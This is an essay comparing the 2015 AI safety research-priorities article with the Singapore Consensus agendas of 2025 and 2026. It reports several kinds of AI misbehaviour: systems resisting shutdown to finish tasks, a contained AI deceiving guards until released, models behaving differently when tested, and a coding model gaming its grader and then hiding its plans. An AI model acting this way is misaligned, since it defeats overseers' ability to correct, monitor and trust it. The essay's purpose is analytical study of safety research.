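# Research-priority agendas from AI safety meetings: the 2015 priorities article and the Singapore Consensus

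## Two meetings, ten years apart, and the agendas they produced

A research-priority agenda is a published list of problems that its writers want researchers to work on and funders to pay for. Two well-known agendas in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm or acting against people's wishes, grew out of meetings of specialists. In January 2015, AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers met in Puerto Rico. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) drew on input from attendees. Ten years later, the government of Singapore hosted a meeting, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents its results. A revised edition followed in July 2026, after a second Singapore meeting.

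An entry in such an agenda describes something that people do not yet know how to do, or do not do well. Russell and colleagues, for example, propose work on decision procedures that would keep a system from trying to avoid shutdown. Song and colleagues want secure infrastructure in which outside auditors can test a company's model thoroughly without exposing the model to theft. A statement of principles, by contrast, sets rules for conduct. The 2015 article cites one, the EPSRC Principles of Robotics, which Margaret Boden and others published in 2011 under the name of a British research council.

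A review of evidence gathers what researchers have already found. The main example in this field is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its first edition appeared in January 2025 and its second on 3 February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe their revised Singapore agenda as an "agenda-focused complement" to that report. In practice, these kinds of document overlap. The safety report's 2026 edition has a companion report that sets out ten principles for managing AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight), including human oversight and giving an agent only the privileges it needs.

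### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Russell and colleagues call their article a natural continuation of earlier efforts and name one, the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the panel in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society of AI researchers. AAAI lists 25 panel members, with Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University as co-chairs. The society asked the panel, among other things, to respond to worries that people might lose control of intelligent machines.

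The members split into three groups, covering long-term outcomes, nearer problems, and ethics and law. They talked for several months by email and telephone, then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The co-chairs liked the parallel with 1975, when molecular biologists had met there to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, but they did not want to push the comparison far. The biologists had met after a moratorium and needed answers urgently, whereas AI scientists described their own field's pace as "somewhat disappointing" (Horvitz and Selman, 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*).

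That interim report, from August 2009, records overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", the idea that computers might one day design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about any large-scale loss of control. The long-term group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But its members also agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable, to minimise unexpected outcomes. The other two groups chose topics that are now familiar: privacy, machines that explain their reasoning, smooth handovers between automation and people, malware that learns, and liability for what autonomous systems do. Most of these topics get a sentence or two, so the report names research areas more than it defines problems.

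In 2014 Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host a planned century-long study of AI's influence on people and society, with a new assessment every five years. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the idea to the panel, whose topics Horvitz thought too large for a single sitting.

Selman described how the mood had shifted since then in his slides at the Puerto Rico conference. The panel, he wrote in *Intelligence Explosion*, had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency, and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, which he attributed mainly to machine perception finally starting to work.

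### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, held "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge provided funding and organisational support. The group photograph shows nearly 80 people, including the three founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and economists and legal scholars. Five members of the AAAI panel, including Selman, are also in the photograph. Horvitz sat on the scientific organising committee.

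The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on AI's economic impact, how and when anyone might create human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Participants had time in the afternoons for breakout groups on the beach. To encourage candid discussion, the organisers let in no journalists and ruled that nobody could share a participant's talk or remarks without permission. As a result, outsiders can read many of the speakers' slides but not the arguments that followed them.

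The agenda reached the public through an open letter, which the Future of Life Institute published shortly after the conference under the same title as the article. The letter is a few paragraphs long and recommends more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". An attached document gives examples of such research. More than 8,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Bengio, Stephen Hawking and Musk. Russell and colleagues count these signatures as support for the priorities in their article. The signatures are good evidence that many people in the field thought the subject respectable and timely, but much weaker evidence about any single problem, since the signatories endorsed a general call with a group of examples attached. The article itself appeared later in 2015 in *AI Magazine*, which AAAI publishes.

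The 2015 priorities article was written with single-task AI systems in mind. The article and the letter list the same recent successes: speech recognition, image classification, autonomous vehicles, machine translation, walking robots and question answering. The short-term half of the article returns repeatedly to self-driving cars, and also discusses automated trading and autonomous weapons. The long-term half covers machines that could learn as broadly as people do. The article claims only that the chance of building them is not negligible, which it says is enough to justify a modest investment, much as a small risk of fire justifies home insurance.

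### Singapore, April 2025 and May 2026

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, organised the next meeting, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, with support from the country's digital ministry. It took place on 26 April 2025. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, noted in her opening remarks (2025) that Singapore was also hosting an international conference of some 8,500 people in the same period. More than 100 participants from universities, companies and governments in 11 countries attended the Exchange, including staff of the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes. Euronews (2025) names OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies.

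The hosts had a political purpose as well as a scientific one. The Singapore Conference on AI, the event series that included the Exchange, says on its page for *The Singapore Consensus* that the document "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus" on the important areas of technical research. Tegmark told Euronews that the intergovernmental AI summit in Paris had left people with the wrong impression that there was no agreement about AI safety, and that Singapore had been clever to show otherwise. That aim matters when reading the agenda, because a document meant to display agreement has little room for disputes over which problem is most important. The first edition came out on 8 May 2025, and the hosts call it a "living document" that remains open to comment.

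The second Exchange took place on 18 and 19 May 2026 at a hotel on the island of Sentosa, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. Teo opened this one too.

Both editions concentrate on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks. Chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) are a familiar example, and by April 2025 the focus also included agents that carry out complex tasks by operating a computer. Capabilities continued to advance between the two meetings. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), leading systems in 2025 reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and completed some programming tasks that would take a person several hours, but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks.

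Bengio and colleagues write that by mid-2026 new models had raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent. On some benchmarks (standardised tests), AI systems outscored PhD-level experts in biological and chemical skills that attackers could misuse. Some systems could tell when they were being tested and behaved differently, which makes a good score harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues also report that agents are consistently less reliable at real work than their benchmark scores suggest. The 2026 edition explicitly excludes narrow systems, including the self-driving cars that were so prominent in the 2015 article.

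### Two people in both efforts

Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark helped lead both efforts. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and was president of the Future of Life Institute when the 2015 article appeared. Both sat on the scientific organising committee for Puerto Rico, wrote the article with Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and served on the Singapore planning committee in 2025 and the steering committee in 2026. Tegmark was also one of the coordinators who wrote up the 2025 edition. Others had smaller roles in both efforts. Bengio signed the open letter and joined both Singapore committees, and Tallinn, who helped fund Puerto Rico, is among the 2026 contributors.

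The two agendas therefore do not come from independent groups, and a problem may appear in both partly because the same people put it there. But the overlap is limited. Russell and Tegmark were two of the eight members of the 2025 committee and two of the fourteen on the next, and most of the 2025 contributors had not been in Puerto Rico.

### Specification, validity, verification and control

Both agendas sort much of their material under engineering terms. A robot vacuum cleaner, an example Russell and colleagues borrow from Russell's textbook, is enough to explain these terms.

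A specification is a precise statement of how a system should behave. Suppose the maker of the vacuum cleaner settles on "clean up as much dirt as possible". Verification means showing that the machine meets that specification; the usual gloss is "did I build the system right?" In its strictest form it is a mathematical proof, and the theorem is conditional:

$$\text{if the environment satisfies } \phi, \text{ then the behaviour satisfies } \psi.$$

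Here $\phi$ stands for the assumptions about the world, perhaps that the floor is level and the dirt sensor works, and $\psi$ stands for the requirement that the robot clean up as much dirt as it can.

Validity concerns whether the specification captures what people need ("did I build the right system?"). Suppose the robot can also empty its own container onto the floor. It can then clean up the most dirt by dumping its load, vacuuming it up and dumping it again until the battery runs out. This satisfies $\psi$ but leaves the floor dirty, so the maker should have written a requirement about the cleanliness of the floor. The proof also gives no assurance if the assumption $\phi$ is false, for example because the room has a staircase.

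Verification cannot fix a bad specification. Proving that satisfying $\psi$ leads to desirable behaviour would require a separate formal definition of "desirable", which nobody has. Russell and colleagues add that programmers often find it harder to write a correct specification than correct code.

In control, people or other software monitor the running system and intervene when it misbehaves. The 2015 article puts the question as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The owner of a vacuum cleaner can notice it dumping dirt and switch it off. The article's long-term worry is that a far more capable system that chooses its actions well would have reason to avoid shutdown, because staying switched on helps it finish almost any task. A system that does not resist being corrected, repurposed or shut down is called "corrigible".

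The two agendas use these words a little differently. Song and colleagues call the second question "validation" and keep "validity" for how well a test measures what it claims to measure. They also use "verification" more loosely. Russell and colleagues mean methods that give high confidence that a system will satisfy a set of formal constraints, while in the Singapore glossary a qualitative justification can count. The definition probably changed because the systems did. An engineer can write down $\phi$ and $\psi$ for a vacuum cleaner, but nobody has written anything like a complete $\psi$ for a chatbot that will answer questions on any subject.

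## How the 2015 article chose its problems

Most of the list existed within three weeks of the Puerto Rico conference. A version dated 23 January 2015 has the same headings, in the same order, as the article that *AI Magazine* printed that December, and most of the wording is identical. In a footnote to the January version, Russell and colleagues say they drafted the first text with "major input" from Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah, two of the conference's local organisers.

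Accounts differ slightly on how much of the list came out of the meeting itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the conference "resulted in" the priorities. According to a notice on the Future of Humanity Institute's website (2015), the open letter was already circulating at the conference, so the organisers had probably prepared some of the material beforehand. They had certainly chosen the main themes. The Future of Life Institute's programme has a session called "Optimizing the economic impact of AI", and the article's first heading is "Optimizing AI's Economic Impact". The article also repeats the programme's quip that if self-driving cars halved annual road deaths in the United States, car makers would get lawsuits and no thank-you notes. The programme's figures are 32,000 deaths and 16,000 lawsuits, and the article's are 40,000 and 20,000.

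People at the meeting also wrote much of the literature the article cites. Its reference list includes work by all three speakers in the economics session and two of the three in the law session. Russell and colleagues thank 18 people by name for comments and cite work by nine of them.

The long-term half draws on an even smaller group of researchers. It cites six 2014 technical reports by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that worked on the theory of safe and very capable AI. It also cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for half a dozen points. Inverse reinforcement learning, one of its main proposals for teaching values to machines, comes from papers that Russell published in 1998 and, with Andrew Ng, in 2000. The entry on how learned concepts carry over to new situations is based on a paper by Tegmark.

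This is understandable, since few people had written on these subjects by 2015, but the list therefore mostly reflects what a connected group of researchers already worked on or worried about. The article describes no accident involving a real AI system. Its standard example of a failure, the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt, comes from a textbook.

Comments over the next ten months led to changes in wording but not in topics. In the January version, one question is how responsibility for autonomous weapons should "be distributed". In the printed version, the question is how it can remain with specific people, and there is a new question about whether oppressors or terrorists would favour such weapons. The printed version also omits some narrow technical suggestions, including three formal methods for modelling moral reasoning.

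### A list of examples

Russell and colleagues call their problems "examples" and warn that the list is not exhaustive. They give no rule for what belongs on it and no criteria for judging research problems, though they suggest six criteria for judging government policies on AI, such as whether a policy can be enforced and whether it would stifle desirable technology.

The open-ended list made broad support possible. People could endorse it without caring about every problem on it, so it could appeal both to a labour economist who didn't believe that machines might one day escape human control and to a logician who worried about superintelligence but cared little about liability law. The signatories of Russell and colleagues' open letter included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. They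 would probably have disagreed about how to rank the problems. *AI Magazine* also printed the letter, with an editor's note that the signatories included many AAAI Fellows, members whom the society has honoured for their work.

The article doesn't rank its problems by importance, so a funder with money for three projects can't learn from it which three to pick. For the same reason, later events can hardly prove it wrong. Its omissions are also hard to interpret. It has no entry on AI systems that discriminate between groups when, say, sorting job applications, and a reader can't tell whether Russell and colleagues rejected the topic or never considered it.

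Russell and colleagues do hint at a ranking in a few places. They write that work on corrigibility "appears tractable and useful", that little work exists on how learned concepts generalise, and that handovers between automated and human driving are a promising area. Tractability and neglect are sensible reasons to prefer one problem to another, but they mention these reasons for only a handful of entries and never compare the entries with each other.

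### Two time horizons and four ways to fail

The article divides its problems into short-term and long-term. The short-term ones begin with economics: which jobs machines will take over and when, which markets (finance and insurance, for example) AI could disrupt, what policies would help people who lose work, and whether GDP per head still measures welfare in a heavily automated economy. To learn whether people can flourish without jobs, Russell and colleagues suggest studying groups that have not needed to work, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of present-day Qatar.

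The entries on law and ethics cover liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and the duties of computer scientists. They also include the machine ethics problem of how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive damage to property.

Computer science comes next, under four headings that each cover a different kind of failure: verification, validity, security and control. Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating a system, and the other three terms have the meanings given earlier. The long-term half uses the same four headings but has no sections on economics or law.

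| Heading | Short-term problems | Long-term problems |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving properties of robots and learning systems in surroundings that the designer only partly knows | Proving properties of systems that rewrite themselves |
| Validity | Defining good behaviour for each use, such as a car's choices in an emergency | Teaching human values to machines; making concepts hold up in new situations; the theory of reasoning and decisions |
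| Security | Removing exploitable bugs; using machine learning to detect intruders and malware | Containers for systems that might themselves cause harm |
| Control | Handing over between automation and people; keeping people in charge of weapons | Systems that accept shutdown; limits on acquiring resources |

The article uses the same headings in its short-term and long-term halves, which presents the unfamiliar problems as extensions of ordinary engineering. Under verification, for example, the short-term half describes seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that runs a computer) that its makers checked mathematically against a formal specification. The long-term half continues from there to machines that redesign themselves. Some topics fit their headings poorly. Questions about the foundations of logic appear under validity, although they have little to do with writing a good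 specification, and research on the likelihood of an intelligence explosion appears under control.

### What a proof leaves open

Russell and colleagues describe two ways a machine with a proof of the form "if $\phi$, then $\psi$" can still behave in ways people don't want. The assumption $\phi$ may be false, as with the staircase, so that the machine violates $\psi$. Or the machine may satisfy $\psi$ and still do something people strongly dislike.

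This undesirable success can come from $\psi$ itself, as it does when the vacuum cleaner dumps its load in order to clean it up again. Some simple bookkeeping shows what goes wrong. Let $F_0$ be the dirt on the floor at the start, $F_T$ the dirt at the end, $S$ the total that the robot sucks up and $D$ the total that it dumps. Dirt does not vanish, so

$$F_T = F_0 - S + D, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad S = F_0 - F_T + D.$$

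A maker who rewards $S$ also rewards dumping. With 100 grams on the floor, a robot that cleans the floor once scores 100. A robot that cleans the floor, then dumps the full load and cleans it up again ten times, scores 1,100 and leaves the floor no cleaner. If the maker rewards a low $F_T$ instead, dumping doesn't raise the robot's reward.

The problem can also lie in $\phi$, even when the robot satisfies $\psi$. Suppose the maker assumes that every small loose object on the floor is rubbish. A robot required to leave the floor bare will then vacuum up a dropped earring. The requirement would have been fine if the assumption had been true. The difference matters because fixing a false $\phi$ takes better knowledge of the surroundings, while fixing a bad $\psi$ takes a better account of what people want.

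For ordinary software, $\phi$ describes a computer, which engineers know exactly. A robot, however, has to work in streets and houses its designer has never seen. Russell and colleagues suggest proving that the robot acts correctly given what it knows. Such a proof doesn't require a model of the whole world, but a robot proven correct in this sense can still cause an accident if its beliefs are mistaken.

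Learning makes verification harder. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees of the form

$$\Pr(\text{error rate} \le \varepsilon) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, for instance, training has at least a 95 per cent chance of producing a system that errs in at most 1 per cent of cases. Most of these results assume that later cases come from the same source as the training examples, which is no longer true when a car trained in California first drives in snow. Russell and colleagues note that even under such assumptions, a meaningful guarantee needs a prohibitively large number of examples.

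Russell and colleagues cite Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who argued in 2008 that some ethical standards take too long to compute. A self-driving car about to crash can't work through every consequence, so ethicists and computer scientists would need to design simpler rules together.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

The long-term section on verification includes an obstacle from mathematical logic. Imagine a program that acts only after proving, in some formal system $T$, that the action is safe. It considers replacing itself with a smarter program that follows the same rule and uses the same $T$. To approve the replacement, it would need to know that whatever its successor proves is true. For any statement $A$, it would need

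$$T \vdash \Box A \rightarrow A,$$

where $\Box A$ means "$T$ proves $A$" and the whole line means "$T$ proves that if $T$ proves $A$, then $A$ is true".

Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, rules this out in general. By the theorem, if $T$ proves $\Box A \rightarrow A$, then $T$ already proves $A$. The program can therefore show that its successor's proof of $A$ would be correct only if $T$ already proves $A$. If $T$ proved $\Box A \rightarrow A$ for every $A$, it would prove every statement, including false ones such as $0 = 1$. The program could trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own, but then each generation would have a weaker logic than the one before.

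Russell and colleagues leave open whether anyone can overcome this problem, and whether other methods of similar strength would run into it. The problem applies to machines that require proof. A program that judged its successor by testing would avoid Löb's theorem but give up the certainty that made proof attractive.

### Learning values, and reasoning with limited knowledge

Under validity, Russell and colleagues doubt that anyone could write down the requirements $\psi$ for a machine that acts on its own across many areas of life. Their example is a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that covers an entire body of law. Writing a literal version is far beyond current ability, and the result would work badly anyway, because lawmakers assume that people with shared background values will interpret the law flexibly.

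Training by reward has a different weakness. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A capable enough system might tamper with its reward signal. For example, a vacuum cleaner could cover its own dirt sensor.

Inverse reinforcement learning offers a possible way around both difficulties. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward and the system finds behaviour that earns it. In the inverse version, the system watches someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. But many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than another. The system also needs an assumption about how competent the person is. Someone who loses a game of chess either wanted to lose or played badly, and the moves alone may not show which.

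The January version describes the observed person as a reinforcement learner, and the December version as a "rational or nearly rational actor", which allows for mistakes but doesn't specify which ones. Russell and colleagues also mention methods that assume different models of human thinking, methods that imitate how people acquire moral values, and Bostrom's review of ways to specify goals indirectly.

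A separate group of entries concerns the theory of reasoning, including logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows logically from its beliefs. An uncalculated digit of $\pi$ follows from the definition of $\pi$, so the theory gives each possible value a probability of 0 or 1. A sensible person who hasn't done the calculation would give each a probability of one in ten. Researchers lacked a satisfactory general account of how to assign such probabilities. A machine would need one to predict the results of calculations it has no time to finish.

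Other entries in the group concern how a reasoner should decide with limited computing time, how it should reason about a world that contains it, and how it should account for links between its own choices and those of others. For example, two copies of one program given the same input will choose the same action, so a copy that treats the other's choice as independent makes a mistake.

Russell and colleagues claim only that solving these problems "may" make very capable systems more reliable and predictable. They describe no failure caused by a gap in the theory, so the practical case for working on these problems is weaker than the case for work on values or shutdown.

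### Shutdown, resources and containers

Corrigibility is the long-term problem that is easiest to state in numbers. Suppose finishing a task is worth $V$ to a system, and there is a probability $p$ that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. Its expected value is $(1-p)V$ if it leaves the switch alone and $V$ if it disables the switch. Whatever the task, a system that maximises expected value will disable the switch as long as the loss from doing so is less than $pV$.

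Giving the system some value $W$ for being switched off leaves a problem whatever $W$ is. If $W$ is less than $V$, the system still has a reason to resist. If $W$ is greater than $V$, it has a reason to provoke its operators into switching it off. If the two are equal, the system is indifferent and has no reason to keep the switch working. Russell and colleagues think it may be possible to design utility functions or decision procedures without these incentives. They cite early work by Nate Soares and others, whose 2015 paper they credit with the term "corrigible".

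The same reasoning applies to resources as well as survival. Information, protection from disruption and freedom to act help with almost any goal, so many different systems could have reason to acquire them. Russell and colleagues connect this with a broader idea from 1995, "stabilization", which Kristian Hammond and others used to describe an agent's actions making its environment suit it better over time. A simple example would be a cleaning robot that locks the door to keep muddy children out.

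The 2015 article asks under what conditions acquiring resources is the best strategy, and suggests experiments with simple systems that show such behaviour. It also suggests "domestic" goals, which are limited in scope, and steep discounting, which makes a system give less weight to later rewards. If each step into the future reduces a reward's value by a tenth, a reward 100 steps away has less than one thirty-thousandth of its full value, so the system has little reason to start a long scheme to gather resources. But discounting would not stop a system from seizing resources that bring quick rewards, and it would make the system neglect useful projects that take a long time.

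If efforts to solve validity and control fail, researchers might still run a system inside a container, an environment that limits what the system can affect. Russell and colleagues note that containing an arbitrary system may be too hard, and that designing a system together with its container may work better. They treat containment as a security problem because the attack would come from inside the container.

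The long-term half ends with the intelligence explosion. Russell and colleagues discuss it mostly by quoting the sceptical 2009 AAAI panel and Horvitz's questions about the loss of control. They don't claim that an explosion is likely.

### The insurance argument

In 2015 nobody knew whether machines with human-like breadth would ever exist, so the long-term problems needed a separate justification. Russell and colleagues compare research on them to home insurance, which is justified by even a small but non-negligible probability of disaster. They add that confident claims that a technology is impossible have often been wrong. For example, Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

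A simple inequality shows what the argument needs. Let $p$ be the probability that such machines arrive, $q$ the amount by which research now would reduce the chance of disaster if they do, $L$ the size of the loss and $C$ the cost of the research. The research is worth paying for if

$$p \, q \, L > C.$$

Russell and colleagues argue that $p$ is not close to zero, and since $L$ could be enormous and $C$ is modest, the inequality looks easy to satisfy.

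The weak point is $q$. A homeowner knows what the insurer will pay after a fire, but nobody can promise that a paper written in 2015 will help with a machine built decades later, whose failures nobody has yet seen. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) gives a partial answer. It predicts that designing safe superintelligent systems will take decades, and argues for starting now, if only to learn how much progress is possible this early. That is a good reason to try a range of problems on a small scale, but not much of a reason to spend heavily on any one of them.

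The historical examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. Rutherford was wrong, but hopeful forecasts fail too, and Russell and colleagues list none of those. They had more direct evidence. According to the same FAQ, most of the AI researchers at Puerto Rico put the odds of human-level AI in this century above 50 per cent, though as invited guests at a conference on the future of AI, they may not have been typical of the field. Russell and colleagues relied instead on a much weaker claim, which readers could accept even if they thought the odds were far lower.

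The argument gives no basis for ranking problems. Suppose two long-term projects cost the same and address the same disaster, but one would cut its probability by 1 percentage point and the other by a tenth of a point. The first is ten times better value whether $p$ is 5 per cent or 50 per cent. The argument concerns only $p$, which is the same for both, so it supports corrigibility and logical uncertainty equally. It also doesn't show how to divide a budget between long-term work and self-driving cars, which were already on the road, because that would require an estimate of $p$, and "non-negligible" could mean 1 per cent or 60.

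### The "anti-AI" charge

The printed article ends with a passage that the January version lacks. In it, Russell and colleagues report that critics, whom they do not name, have called their agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI". They "vigorously contest" the label, replying that AI's growing abilities will plainly increase its effects on society and that AI researchers have a duty to make those effects beneficial.

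The reply is mostly about motives, but the list is better evidence. None of the problems on it involves slowing AI progress, and solving several of them would make AI more useful. The closest to a restriction is a possible ban on autonomous weapons, but Russell and colleagues leave open whether "autonomy" could be defined precisely enough and whether a ban could be enforced. In its FAQ, however, the Future of Life Institute defends a separate open letter in favour of banning offensive autonomous weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control.

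### What the longer survey contained

The institute also issued *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which reuses most of the January text and expands it from eight pages to 27. Its acknowledgments include Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, for a list of strategic research projects, and MIRI for its technical agenda. Kramar and Mallah contributed again, as did Tegmark.

The survey has no date. The institute's web page for *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2016) gives 25 January 2016, but the shared passages follow the January 2015 wording, so the writers probably finished most of it during 2015. They address it partly to "potential grantees" and admit that some of its questions will prove less useful than others. Russell and colleagues say only that their own list is incomplete.

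Several subjects in the survey have no section in the *AI Magazine* article. One is forecasting, which covers how fast AI will progress, how governments might react, and whether several projects could reach superintelligence at about the same time. Another is ordinary but dangerous software bugs, such as numerical errors that testing misses and that appear only in long runs. A third is "oracle" systems, which only answer questions. The survey's writers doubt that these are automatically safe, because a system trying to improve its answers might manipulate its users into running experiments for it.

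More than a page of the article is about goal stability, the question of whether a system that improves itself will keep the goals its designers gave it. One difficulty appears in the example of a machine whose goal is to get as many human souls into heaven as possible. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then concludes from studying the brain that souls do not exist. Its goal no longer refers to anything, and its designers never told it what to do in that case. Any goal that relies on a mistaken picture of the world could fail in the same way.

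The survey also covers containment in much more detail than the article, which has one paragraph on the subject. The survey has separate lists of questions on software, hardware and the people in charge. One proposal is to repeat an experiment in which a person plays a confined AI and tries to talk a human guard into releasing it. Others concern "tripwires", alarms that would shut a system down if it used memory or communication channels in unexpected ways.

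The most important omission from Russell and colleagues' article is deception by an AI system. A harmful system in a well-built container might behave well until people trusted it enough to let it out, so watching its behaviour would not be enough. The survey concludes that people must be able to inspect a system's reasoning, and that this may matter even more than the container. It proposes studying how easily researchers could read the beliefs and goals of different kinds of AI system from the outside. Russell and colleagues' article has no entry on reading a system's goals either.

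## How the Singapore Consensus chose its problems, and how it was revised in 2026

Most of the problems in the Singapore agenda came from other agendas. Song and colleagues started with the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report and added material from 13 other documents. Three were from AI companies: Anthropic's recommended research directions, OpenAI's account of how it thinks about safety, and Google DeepMind's approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. Two were from government bodies: the research areas that the UK's AI Security Institute offered to fund in 2025, and guidelines on misuse from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Most of the others are academic papers, such as a 2024 survey by Anwar and others of the obstacles to making large language models safe.

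The 2015 article is not one of the 13, although two of its three writers sat on the Singapore planning committee. Song and colleagues cite it once, as one of four references for the claim that AI systems can develop sabotage behaviours.

The eight committee members, all from universities or academic institutes, turned this material into a consultation draft and sent it to everyone taking part in the Exchange. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the draft went through several revisions. Five people coordinated the writing: Tegmark, the researchers Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper, and two officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The Singapore Consensus came out 12 days after the meeting.

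Song and colleagues wanted the text to bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". They mention no vote or threshold for consensus and don't list rejected proposals, so readers can't tell whether an entry had strong support or simply met no objection. Contributors took part as individuals, so an OpenAI employee's name on the contributor list doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

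Using existing agendas saved a lot of work and meant that somebody had already argued for most of the problems in detail. But a problem missing from all the source documents could get in only if a participant raised it. The sources also used the same words in incompatible ways, so Song and colleagues added a glossary, which they present as a record of their own usage and not as a proposal for everyone else.

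### What the scope rules left out

Song and colleagues limit the agenda to technical research and exclude research on AI policy. If an AI agent empties a customer's bank account, for example, the agenda covers how to record the agent's actions so that a court can reconstruct them, but not how the court should divide the blame. They stress that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient, so the exclusion doesn't mean they think policy matters less.

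They also want research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". This criterion is hard to apply because many methods do both. Scalable oversight techniques, for instance, let less capable overseers supervise more capable systems. These techniques could catch a dangerous system, but they could also help a company build systems that people can't reliably monitor. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues raise this problem and warn against "safetywashing", which means justifying research as safety work when it has no net benefit for safety, but they keep scalable oversight on the list.

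The restriction to general-purpose AI excludes programs that do a single job, such as reading X-rays or scoring loan applications. Song and colleagues take the definition from the International AI Safety Report and don't argue for the restriction, but elsewhere in the agenda they write that systems are hardest to control when they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, which suggests a reason. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one domain but has no autonomy. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. Even a self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would pose a negligible risk of escaping control, because it could only drive.

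That is a good reason to leave narrow systems out of research on loss of control, but a weaker reason to leave them out of safety research altogether, since a loan program can treat applicants unfairly while remaining under human control.

The required agreement is about whether a problem deserves study, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about the danger. Song and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts consider loss of control within the next several years implausible and others consider it likely. They still devote a section to assessing the risk and treat the disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence.

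This probably explains how such a varied group could endorse one list. The contributors included people from MIRI, whose theoretical reports the 2015 article relied on, and employees of Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. The list also has no budget attached, so a participant who doubted the value of a topic lost little by leaving it in.

### Assessment, development and control

The 2025 edition sorts research into three areas. Risk assessment covers how severe and how likely a harm is. Development covers methods for building a system that behaves as intended, and control covers monitoring and intervention once the system is running.

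The section on risk assessment is largely about the weakness of current tests. One AI system, for example, consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, and people discovered this only after its release. Song and colleagues want better ways to draw out hidden abilities, and trials that compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without an AI system's help. They also want secure infrastructure for outside auditors, ideally "double-blind". The auditors would examine a model without direct access to its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the developer would not know exactly which tests they ran, making it harder to prepare a model for a particular test.

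The development section covers specification, design and verification, in that order. One example shows how difficult specification is. An AI system doing programming tasks found weaknesses in how its developer scored the work, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them. The section also covers making models resist attack, finding out how they work internally, and proving properties of the code they write.

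The control section ranges from off-switches to ways of tracing which AI system produced an image. It cites Ashby's Law, a principle from cybernetics (the study of control and communication) that a controller generally needs at least as much complexity as the thing it controls. People supervising a system that thinks faster and knows more than they do will therefore need help, probably from other AI systems.

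The three areas overlap. For example, a company might put a filter in front of a language model to block questions about biological weapons. The filter is a form of control if the system is the model alone, but building it belongs under development if the system includes the filter.

Song and colleagues call this arrangement defence in depth, which means relying on several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose testing, safe design and monitoring each miss one dangerous failure in ten. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same failure is

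$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001.$$

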